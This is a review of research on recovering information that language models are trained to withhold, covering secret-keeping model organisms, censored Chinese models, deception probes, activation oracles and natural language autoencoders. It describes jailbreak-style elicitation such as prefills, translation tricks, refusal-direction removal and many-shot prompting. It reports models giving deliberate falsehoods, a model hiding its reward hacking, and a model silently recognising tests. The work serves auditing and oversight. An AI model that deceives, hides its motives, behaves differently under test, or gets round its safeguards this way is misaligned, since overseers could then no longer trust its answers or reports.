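The gender model is the most informative case because the team chose questions for which gender hardly matters. A reply about posture at a desk, for example, gives the auditor little evidence of the secret. When the male version answered that question, "masculinity" was the sixth most probable token in the logit lens at the chosen position, and "women" ranked 38th. Words for both genders often appeared together, though those at the top generally matched the secret. Token similarity worked about as well as the logit lens on the female version but much worse on the male one, where it often ranked words for women above words for men. An auditor who did not already know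 the secret could not have told which version's results were misleading.

### Results on direct questions

On two of the three models, prefill and sampling the user's turn both let the auditor recover the secret instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. White-box readings also beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin.

How well a prefill worked depended heavily on its wording, at least for the gender model. The team tried ten prefills on a separate set of questions before choosing one for the test. The best scored 88 percent, but five of the ten scored between 45 and 53 percent, about as well as guessing. For the secret instruction, all ten scored at least 98 percent. The researchers could pick the best prefill because they knew the secret. An auditor who doesn't know it would have to rely on prefills that worked on other models, or check whether answers from different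 prefills agree.

Nearly every method failed to recover the secret word in the revised version of the experiment. With prefills, the model usually gave a word instead of refusing, but it was the wrong one, such as "secret". Nine of the ten prefills never produced the right word in the tuning runs, and the tenth did so 5 percent of the time. Counting only refusals would have classified many of these replies as successful jailbreaks.

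The researchers noticed that the model occasionally gave the word in another language. Asking for a translation did not work alone, but the success rate rose dramatically when they combined it with a prefill. They suspect that training suppressed the English token for "gold" while leaving the concept intact. If so, the ordinary prefill failed because of how the team trained this model, and prefills may do better against refusals that do not target a single token.

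On their own, noise and high temperature revealed only slightly more secrets, mostly because the replies became less coherent and included stray clues, such as a gendered emoji. Combining noise with the best prefill raised the success rate on the secret-word model from 5 to 17 percent, but noise made prefills less effective on the other two models.

Prompting with many worked examples also failed on all three models. Shrivastava and Holtzman got a reply every time with only five examples, but their examples closely resembled the question they wanted answered, while the ones used here involved unrelated secrets, such as a Wi-Fi password. In preliminary tests, the team got better results from the secret instruction model with examples of an assistant decoding other instructions. The team left those examples out of the comparison because an auditor would already need to know how the encoding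 worked to write them.

### Why a refusal can leave nothing to read

According to the researchers, the white-box results were weaker because a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret. The Taboo model has to compute something about gold to give a clue about it, but it can refuse to reveal the secret word just by recognising the demand. The knowledge is still in the weights, but the methods read hidden states, where the secret appeared in only a fraction of the replies to direct questions.

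The secret instruction model supports this account. Its secret is part of the prompt, so the model processes it whether or not it refuses. With this model, token similarity worked better on direct questions than on ordinary ones, where words related to the topic of the conversation interfered. The hidden states showed the model decoding the instruction piece by piece, with each English word appearing around the point where its encoded form was complete.

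The same reasoning helps explain why Shrivastava and Holtzman could predict answers from a neutral sentence. Their sentence named an occupation or a country, which was apparently enough to bring up many of the model's associations with it. A demand for the secret word, by contrast, contains nothing related to gold.

An auditor who can read hidden states should therefore ask questions that require the model to use what it is hiding, and read the states while it answers. This would have been an unfair advantage in a test of direct questions, but it is sensible in an audit. Such questions often make the replies more revealing too, which makes reading hidden states less useful. If the Taboo model describes a metal that is also a colour, an auditor can guess the secret word with little need for the logit lens. Reading hidden states adds most when the model uses the secret without revealing it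 in its reply, as the gender model did with the question about posture.

### The revised result

In the first version of the study, white-box methods performed best on the secret word, even when the questions were direct. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, because a model that refuses without recalling gold should have nothing about gold in its hidden states.

A side effect of narrow training probably accounts for the discrepancy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals, across three model families and sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a single topic shifted the hidden states towards that topic even on unrelated text. When the researchers averaged the shift and added an amplified copy to the hidden states, the models often wrote text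 that revealed the topic. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift.

All 450 of the Taboo model's original training examples came from the guessing game. A model trained this way could carry a trace of "gold" everywhere, including in its refusals, and the logit lens would detect it even when the model wasn't using the word. When the team mixed unrelated chat data into the training, white-box methods lost their advantage. Prefill-based methods then performed best on all three models, though they failed to recover the secret word only slightly less often than the other methods did.

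So the original result reflected the training data as much as the logit lens. The revised version does not show that reading hidden states is the better choice when a model is trained to keep one specific fact secret, though the first version seemed to.

### How much the training method matters

However, mixing in other data does not reliably make a trained secret harder to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods on two base models of about 1 billion parameters, then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it.

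A stronger quirk is easier to detect by any method, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Most models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the reference model's. White-box methods still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. In a summary of an earlier draft of *The Model Organism Lottery*, which covered 54 models, the researchers report that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not consistently make quirks harder to find. Minder and colleagues had seen a clear drop in detectability with only one unrelated example for every ten on the topic.

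Two ways of training often produced models that were harder to read. In the first, the researchers rewrote a small part of the base model's original post-training data instead of fine-tuning the model separately, which is closer to how a commercial model acquires its refusals. In the second, they trained a different base model on replies from a model that already had the quirk. White-box methods generally did far worse on models trained this second way. These methods were also much weaker without the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor of a commercial system usually doesn't have.

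These models had quirks rather than secrets and were much smaller than Gemma 2 9B, so the results do not show how the Taboo model would have behaved under each training method. Still, they make it unwise to rely on any one trained model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing white-box methods on models trained in many different ways and averaging the results.

These tests are also limited because auditors usually know what kind of secret to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used the gender model to test two automated ways of finding differences between models, one based on a language model and the other on an autoencoder. Both compared its replies with the original model's on 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, with no hint that gender was involved. Neither found the assumption about gender, because it rarely affected the replies. They instead found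 side effects of the fine-tuning, which made answers shorter and less detailed, and some of them repetitive or incomplete. The method based on a language model also detected made-up facts. A prefill that asks for the user's gender gets the right answer over 90 percent of the time, but an auditor first has to think of asking about gender.

Artificial training can distort the black-box results too. The gender model learned to keep its secret in half an hour of training on 150 refusals, all about the same question. Companies train their models to refuse over a much longer process and may specifically train them to recover from prefills, so the 90 percent figure is probably too high for commercial models. Models that Chinese developers have trained to avoid political topics are a more natural test because nobody designed their refusals for an experiment.

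## Politically censored Chinese models

Chinese developers train many of their models to withhold information about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses this censorship to compare ways of recovering information that a model has been trained to suppress.

The models often withhold information by giving false answers instead of refusing. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused only 6 percent of the time on a set of 90 sensitive questions, but 37 percent of its answers contained falsehoods. It also answered some of the questions correctly, so it evidently contains some of the information. Unlike a refusal, a confident falsehood doesn't alert the user that something is missing.

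### Questions and reference facts

The researchers started with 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan, COVID-19, the Great Leap Forward and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each topic, and Qwen3-32B answered every question five times. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, giving 0 for a falsehood, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average grades, using 90 for the test and 10 to choose settings.

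To find out what a full answer should contain, the team sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not have this censorship. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, the team merged duplicates, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the remaining claims. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question. One is that Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. The list reflects what Western language models agree on, which is probably good enough for well-documented events but less reliable for disputed ones.

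The team tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and scored them in two ways. In the first, Gemini 3 Flash judged separately whether each answer was a refusal, how honest it was overall, and which reference facts it mentioned or contradicted. The researchers call the second method interrogation. They had each model answer every question ten times, pooled the ten answers, and classified each reference fact as mentioned, contradicted or never mentioned.

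The pooled score better reflects what an auditor would do, since asking again takes little effort. Asking Qwen3-32B ten times without any special method raised the share of facts it mentioned from 45 to 69 percent. Only one of the methods below raised the share for a single answer by more than those 24 points.

### The methods compared

Several of the methods are familiar from the experiments on secret-keeping models, but the team adapted them to factual questions:

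- The system prompt told the model to be honest.
- The prefill turned the question into the opening words of a statement, without adding information.
- Completion without the chat format left out the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The question became part of an ordinary document, which the model continued as a base model would.
- The 16 worked examples were questions on other subjects, with truthful answers that the model itself had written earlier.
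- Two methods changed the hidden states. One removed the refusal direction, and the other steered the model with a vector for honest as opposed to deceptive statements.
- Honesty fine-tuning trained the model on up to 5,000 short conversations. In each, the assistant gives a reply that may be deceptive, the user asks whether it was honest, and the assistant answers truthfully. The conversations were not about the censored topics.

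The table gives the percentage of reference facts mentioned in single answers and in ten pooled answers, and the percentage of single answers that contained falsehoods.

| Method | 32B, single | 32B, pooled | 32B, false | 8B, single | 8B, pooled | 8B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.8 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 45.4 |
| System prompt | 57.2 | 76.1 | 35.2 | 17.3 | 26.9 | 36.2 |
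| Prefill | 52.3 | 77.4 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| Sampling the user's turn | 46.6 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 8.6 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Completion without chat format | 53.5 | 85.1 | 16.9 | 29.2 | 60.9 | 29.4 |
| 16 worked examples | 72.3 | 85.9 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Refusal direction removed | 61.2 | 85.7 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 42.5 | 57.8 |
| Steering | 61.8 | 84.9 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4 | 77.3 | 32.9 | 52.3 | 73.2 | 37.0 |

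GPT-4.1 mini mentioned 82 percent of the facts in single answers and 98 percent in pooled answers. These figures are a generous upper limit because the facts came from its own answers.

With the answers pooled, four methods recovered about 85 percent of the facts from Qwen3-32B. Two of them, completion and worked examples, need no access to the model's internals, so changing the hidden states brought no advantage.

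In the smaller model, by contrast, honesty fine-tuning raised the pooled share from 26 to 73 percent, well ahead of every other method. The training conversations did not contain the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier or guessed them. Some are easy to guess once an answer is critical in tone, such as that videos of a violent police operation in Hong Kong circulated widely on social media. The 73 percent may therefore slightly overstate what the model had learned.

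Removing the refusal direction from this model reduced refusals from 18 percent to under 1 percent, but raised the share of answers with falsehoods from 45 to 58 percent.

None of the methods eliminated falsehoods, and some of the remaining errors seem to come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than censorship. For example, in the published transcripts, several of Qwen3-32B's answers about how China treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after he won the Nobel Peace Prize correctly state that his wife was under house arrest but get her name wrong, and the wrong name varies between answers.

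### Why the successful methods work

Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of their best methods weaken the censorship without making the model more honest. Examples from random chats, unrelated to truthfulness, also noticeably improved the answers. They suggest that developers may train censorship mostly on single questions, so it weakens when a long conversation comes first. This explanation does not account for why the benefit peaked at 16 examples and then declined.

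Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat instructions and replies, also made the models more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the replies. The original replies may have carried over some habits of the Western model that wrote them. This is less of a concern for the main fine-tuning result, because Qwen3-32B wrote the honest assessments in that dataset.

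Worked examples about unrelated matters had failed on all three secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues trained. Sampling the user's turn shows the reverse pattern. It recovered two of those three secrets more than 90 percent of the time, but on the censored models it recovered fewer facts than asking ten times. The smaller model usually wrote only a few words for the user. Qwen3-32B often finished the user's sentence and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was almost always censored.

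The kind of information probably matters, because users might mention their own gender in passing but rarely explain the history of Tibet to a chatbot. These reversals are a good reason not to choose an auditing method based on artificial secrets alone.

### Autoencoders and censored facts

The team also looked for withheld facts with a sparse autoencoder, which had produced useful clues about the Taboo model's secret word. They trained one with about 65,000 features on web text and chats. When they generated descriptions of the features, they left out text that mentioned the sensitive topics. Otherwise a description could have revealed a fact that came from that text rather than from the model.

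A few features related to information that wasn't in the question. For a question about how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests, one active feature concerned handing out leaflets, which practitioners of this banned spiritual movement often do. But most features responded only to particular words in the text. The researchers found no evidence that the method was effective and left it out of their main results.

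A list of features is also poorly suited to historical facts. A secret word can match a single feature, but a historical fact links a person to an event, a place and a date. For example, a reader who sees features for "detention" and "2008" can't tell from them who was detained that year.

Related tools may be better at finding the censorship itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on two models at once to show how they differ, and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a Qwen3 model and another in a DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers wrote 30 political questions to measure how these features affect the models' answers. Such a feature could help an auditor discover that a model is slanted or steer it away from the slant, but it does not contain the facts that the model leaves out.

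### Results on much larger models

Completion without the chat format and worked examples also worked on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. These are the shares of facts in single answers, with the pooled shares in brackets:

| Model | No method | Completion | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.8% (26.1%) | 61.8% (86.7%) | 74.4% (92.0%) |
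| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% (41.3%) | 60.5% (91.7%) | 61.8% (87.4%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% (39.5%) | 52.6% (80.5%) | 45.2% (67.2%) |

All three models revealed less than Qwen3-32B when asked normally, but DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 reached higher pooled shares than Qwen3-32B once the team applied the better of the two methods. These two models appear to be more heavily censored but also to know more. The reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering often mentioned that the user had asked a wide range of factual questions earlier, so the worked examples seem to have affected its decision to answer.

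The team did not try steering these models, removing their refusal direction or fine-tuning them, because all three methods require loading the model onto GPUs, and these models are very large. The results therefore show that black-box methods scale well, but they do not show that black-box methods beat white-box methods at this size.

### Questions that models always refuse

The choice of questions favours some methods over others. Refusals scored 50 and falsehoods 0, so a question that Qwen3-32B always refused would have averaged 50 and ranked behind those it answered falsely. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted to study models that sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth. They expect removing the refusal direction to work best on questions that a model always refuses.

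This seems likely, since the method did about as well as the best alternatives on Qwen3-32B even though it had few refusals to remove. The selection also makes repeated questioning look more effective, because asking ten times helps if a model occasionally tells the truth but not if it refuses every time.

Removing a direction can also damage the answers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, computed a direction for political sensitivity from 24 questions about censored Chinese topics and 24 matched controls. Frank then subtracted α times a hidden state's component along that direction, but otherwise followed Arditi and colleagues' method for removing the refusal direction. In Qwen3-8B, this stopped the refusals, but Frank classed 72 percent of the resulting answers as confabulation, and only 1 percent were accurate. Some of the confabulated answers replaced the Tiananmen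 protests with Pearl Harbor.

Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship, but the strength of the edit may partly explain the wrong events. Removing the direction exactly would take α = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. The edit multiplies the component by 1 − α, so α = 8, the value that eliminated refusals, reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Applying the same method to a direction for safety refusals produced no wrong events, which supports Frank's interpretation. However, the same α makes a smaller change if a political question activates the safety direction only weakly.

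Frank reports that removing the political direction from three other models gave mostly accurate answers, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. One of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no Chinese political censorship to remove.

### Withholding without refusing

The language of a question also affects whether a model withholds information. GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected, for instance by referring users to official channels, in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent of those in English. Asking in another language may therefore be one of the easiest ways to recover withheld information.

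Frank also found signs that Alibaba's smaller models have moved from refusal towards propaganda. Of 16 questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none but received the maximum score for following the government's narrative. The sample is small, and a single AI model assigned the scores. The pattern does not hold for the whole family, because Qwen3.5-397B refused 19 percent of the questions that Casademunt and colleagues asked. Still, if more developers replace refusals with slanted answers, auditors will increasingly need to identify false answers.

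### Detecting false answers with a probe

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reveal that an answer is false. They trained a linear probe on 306 contrastive pairs unrelated to Chinese politics. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The user has asked for accurate information in one version and for false information in the other. Because the statements are identical, the probe has to distinguish them by how the instruction affects the hidden state h:

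P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The team chose the wording of the instructions and the layer by testing many combinations. They then set the alarm threshold so the probe would flag about 1 percent of ordinary chat replies.

The team's main black-box alternative was to show the model its own answer, presented as another model's, and ask whether the answer was accurate. They also tried to get a confession by asking the model, after it answered, whether its answer contained false or biased statements. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed, so guessing scores 50 percent.

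| Model and method | False answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, self-grading | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, self-grading | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, confession | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

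The probe nearly matched self-grading on the smaller model but was 15 points worse on Qwen3-32B. The percentages and error margins suggest that the smaller model gave only about 30 truthful answers, so the false-alarm rate on that model is uncertain. The probe's main advantage is that it uses less compute, since it needs only one weighted sum per hidden state, while self-grading often requires the model to write a long response.

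On Qwen3-32B, a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary replies flagged 43 percent of truthful answers on censored topics, so the probe may respond partly to the topic or to a guarded tone. Topics are easy to detect in hidden states. Frank found that a probe could perfectly separate 48 training questions into political and non-political ones, but it did equally well when he shuffled the labels. The probe for false answers did at least work on material unlike its training data.

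Later probes did much better. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reused the 90 questions but trained its probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant says something it should know is false. Some of the probes also took input from more layers and tokens. On five of the six models tested, all four types of probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random false answer higher than a random truthful one.

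This figure cannot be compared directly with the balanced accuracies above, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge considered clearly false or clearly true. They also found that the larger Qwen3.5 models told fewer political falsehoods. One of these models was Qwen3.5-397B, so researchers with enough computing power can use white-box methods on models of this size.

When grading its own answers, Qwen3-32B flagged four-fifths of the false ones. This is evidence against Hollinsworth and colleagues' argument that monitors which read only text should fail here if all the available monitors are Chinese models with the same censorship. In a separate test on models that deny having a hidden goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gave to admitting or denying a lie were about as informative as their best type of probe (median AUC 0.91 for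 both). Reading hidden states may therefore add little when a model can be prompted to assess its own answers.

### Flagging a falsehood and recovering a fact

Neither type of lie detector supplies the missing information. If a model's answer gives 1998 as the year Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China, a probe may flag the answer as false, but its score does not identify 1996 as the correct year.

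A detector can still help an auditor choose among answers the model has already given. How well this works depends on how many of those answers are true. Suppose the smaller model gives 100 answers and 10 are truthful. At the error rates in the table, the probe would pass about 10 truthful answers and 28 false ones, while self-grading would pass about 7 truthful and 4 false. Most of the answers that pass the probe would be false, even though the two methods have almost the same balanced accuracy.

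An auditor could also use a detector to recover facts by testing a list of possible answers. With 20 candidate years and the probe's error rates on Qwen3-32B, about three wrong years would pass, and the right one would pass only 57 percent of the time. This estimate assumes that the error rates for full answers also apply to short statements about a year. The method also requires a list short enough to test, which is possible for a year but not for an account of what happened to a dissident's family. Recovering such an account from hidden states requires a method that produces sentences, so researchers have also tried activation oracles on censored topics.

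## Language models trained to read activations

Activation oracles take written questions about another model's hidden states and answer in ordinary sentences, so one oracle can handle questions that would each need a separate probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for three open models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, building on LatentQA, a method Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

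The oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study (the target), so both store most of the same facts. This makes it hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from facts stored in the target, facts stored in the oracle, or text that the oracle has reconstructed.

### How an oracle reads a hidden state

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned each reader on about a million examples of three kinds:

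- About 64,000 were questions about system prompts. The target had an instruction to adopt a persona or observe some limit, and the reader had to answer questions such as what tone the assistant took.
- About 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive or whether a statement was true.
- About 600,000 asked the reader to write the words that came just before or after the tokens whose hidden states it received.

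The last kind of training data needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like. It also trains the reader to reconstruct nearby text. All the hidden states used in training came from the original models, so no reader was trained on hidden states from a model with a secret.

Asking a question takes four steps:

1. The researcher runs the target on a prompt and saves the hidden states of some tokens at one layer.
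2. The researcher writes a prompt for the reader that contains the layer's number, one placeholder token for each saved state, and the question.
3. After the reader's second layer, a program adds each saved state to the reader's own hidden state at the matching placeholder.
4. The reader continues as usual and writes an answer.

The addition in the third step follows this formula:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

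Here h is the reader's hidden state at the placeholder, v is the saved state, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, the program adds a quarter of v. This scaling keeps the direction of v but discards its original length, so the same reader can accept states from different layers, or even the difference between two states.

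### Scores on the secret-keeping models

Karvonen and colleagues tested their readers on the three kinds of secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained. They used the direct questions, on which earlier white-box methods had done poorly. They also tried two wordings of the question to the reader and chose the better one.

The reader named the secret word in 21 percent of trials, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. It scored 59 percent on the encoded instruction, compared with 52 percent, and also beat the white-box methods on the user's gender. The best black-box method for all three secrets was to let the model complete the user's turn. The reader matched or beat this method on the word and the gender but did worse on the encoded instruction, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work. Cywiński and colleagues had scored more than 90 percent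 on the encoded instruction by prompting.

The scores for the earlier methods come from Cywiński and colleagues, whose results for the secret word differ between the first version of their paper and the revision. Karvonen and colleagues appear to have used the revision. They say the training data for the word and gender models was 90 percent general chat, which fits the revision's ratio of ten unrelated examples to each one about the secret. Their best white-box score of 4 percent also fits the revision, where nearly every method failed on the word. However, they describe 20 secret-word models, while Cywiński and colleagues name only three words ("gold", "moon" and "flag"). The scores of 21 and 4 percent may therefore come from different sets of models.

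The comparison on the encoded instruction may also favour the reader. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that cannot decode Base64, so that it had to rely on what the methods extracted. The reader, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, received hidden states for the whole prompt, including the encoded text, so it may have reconstructed that text and decoded it itself.

The secret-word experiment is a cleaner test because the prompts contained no clue to the word and the reader had never learned which word was secret. In a second experiment with the same advantage, Karvonen and colleagues taught target models facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods and countries of origin. They then gave the target a sentence containing only a person's name and asked the reader about the other facts. Readers for the open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared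 with about 5 percent for an untrained copy of the model. The reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly.

These results are good evidence that readers can extract facts from hidden states, but the accuracy is low. The target models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about the same people when the researchers asked them directly. The gap suggests that a name alone brings only some of the stored facts into the hidden states, or that the reader misses many of them. It does not show how reading compares with a jailbreak, because nobody had trained the target models to refuse.

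### Recovering instructions from the prompt

Sometimes the hidden information is in the target's prompt instead of its weights. A company may give its chatbot a system prompt with an undisclosed goal, or an attacker may plant instructions in a document the chatbot reads (prompt injection). In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a reader to list all the instructions a model has received.

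PRISM receives the hidden states of the last 128 tokens of the target's reply, but none from the prompt. It gets no question and always writes a list. The team first trained it on about 280,000 prompts with known instructions, then used reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of the true instructions that appear in the list. Hallucination is the share of listed items that have no support in the prompt or the reply. Suppose a prompt contains five instructions and PRISM lists four items, three correct and one invented. Then coverage is 3/5, hallucination is 1/4, and the reward is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.5. The length penalty applies only to lists that are much too long or too short.

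The team tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts for Qwen3.5-9B, divided equally among four types. To find out where the information came from, they repeated the test with the same replies but prevented the reply's tokens from drawing on the prompt while the model computed their hidden states. In another version, they replaced the user's prompt with a neutral placeholder. The table shows coverage:

| Type of prompt | Normal | Access to prompt blocked | User's prompt removed |
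|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 97.7% | 93.0% | 83.4% |
| Rules about role, style or format | 76.1% | 48.1% | 32.2% |
| Hidden objectives | 64.6% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompt injections | 68.5% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.8% | 44.3% |

For ordinary tasks, PRISM hardly needs the prompt because the reply makes the request obvious. Coverage of hidden objectives falls by half when the prompt is blocked, which suggests that the hidden states carry information about the objective that the reply does not reveal. Part of the drop may occur because PRISM was not trained on hidden states computed with the prompt blocked. Gressel and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as a test of robustness, not as an exact measure of how much the prompt and the reply each contribute.

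An activation oracle for the same target reached an average coverage of 53.6 percent. The team also scored the covert and injected instructions without the harmless ones in the same prompts. PRISM recovered 76 percent of the covert and injected instructions, and the activation oracle recovered 45 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recovered 55 percent from the text of the reply alone, more than the general-purpose oracle recovered from the hidden states.

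PRISM also works when the target refuses. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 adversarial requests from a standard jailbreak collection, but PRISM still recovered 62 percent of the adversarial instructions in them. It recovered the request rather than the refused answer, which would have to come from the target's weights and which PRISM was not trained to find.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the hidden state

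Karvonen and colleagues could train their readers only on questions whose answers they already knew. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way for Anthropic to train a reader without known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target:

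1. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state, h, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Its output is ĥ.

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the state more accurately. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

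FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always outputs this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of the squared error from always outputting the average, so the typical error is about 55 percent as large (√0.3 ≈ 0.55).

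A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

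Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

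The descriptions also contained signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. On seven of 16 evaluations, the model never wrote that it was being tested, but the descriptions indicated that it recognised the test in more than 5 percent of transcripts. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower these rates. The researchers have no independent record of how the model interpreted the situation, so they use the rates only to compare conditions.

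The audit most similar to recovering a refused secret used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to hide that it did so. An AI agent with an NLA could find the hidden motive without access to the training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder did not do so reliably. The layer mattered, because NLAs for a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

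Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that readers should be sceptical of individual factual claims in the descriptions. NLAs produce false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. General themes are more reliable than details. For a text about Korean history, for example, one description included a historical source that the text never mentioned. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify single claims.

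This is a serious weakness for recovering refused information, which is often a name, a date or a quantity. An NLA may show that a model is withholding something about a dissident's arrest, but an auditor should not trust the year the NLA gives.

### Answers from reconstructed text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers need hidden states. They call information privileged if one can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Earlier studies asked readers questions such as which currency a country uses, and gave them the hidden states from a text that names the country. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and gave it the text itself.

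With Llama 3.1 8B, a reader trained on LatentQA and the text-only copy both averaged 64 percent. With Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61 percent and the text-only copy scored 68 percent. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a reader extracts knowledge from the target.

They also showed that text inversion can work by training a separate model to rebuild the input text from hidden states, then having an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This method matched or beat the reader on four of the six kinds of question. The reader may not work this way, but these questions cannot show that it does more than rebuild the text and answer from it.

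A stricter test compares activations from the same words in different contexts. In March 2026, researchers gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary detail, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 short passages of the model's reasoning that could appear with either version, such as the start of a sentence about what to do next. They then gave an activation oracle the hidden states for each passage from both versions and asked whether information was missing. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of the 54 passages. It never identified the missing detail, and it reported missing information in 59 percent of the cases where nothing was missing.

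This is strong evidence that the reader was insensitive to the difference, but the cause may lie partly in the target model, Qwen3-32B. If it did not detect that a detail was missing, its hidden states may have contained no information about the gap.

The same researchers also edited the target's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason for changing course, but kept the words the same at the point where they read its activations. The oracle sometimes updated its explanation correctly, but each time it did, it repeated a keyword from the text immediately before that point.

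In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the poor results in the March tests reflect how the researchers scored them. When asked whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, an oracle they tested was right only 50 percent of the time because it nearly always answered "no". The logit margin between "yes" and "no" was much more informative, with an AUC of 0.83. The scoring method cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the March researchers also calculated an AUC for this task and got 0.60, though from only 20 prompts.

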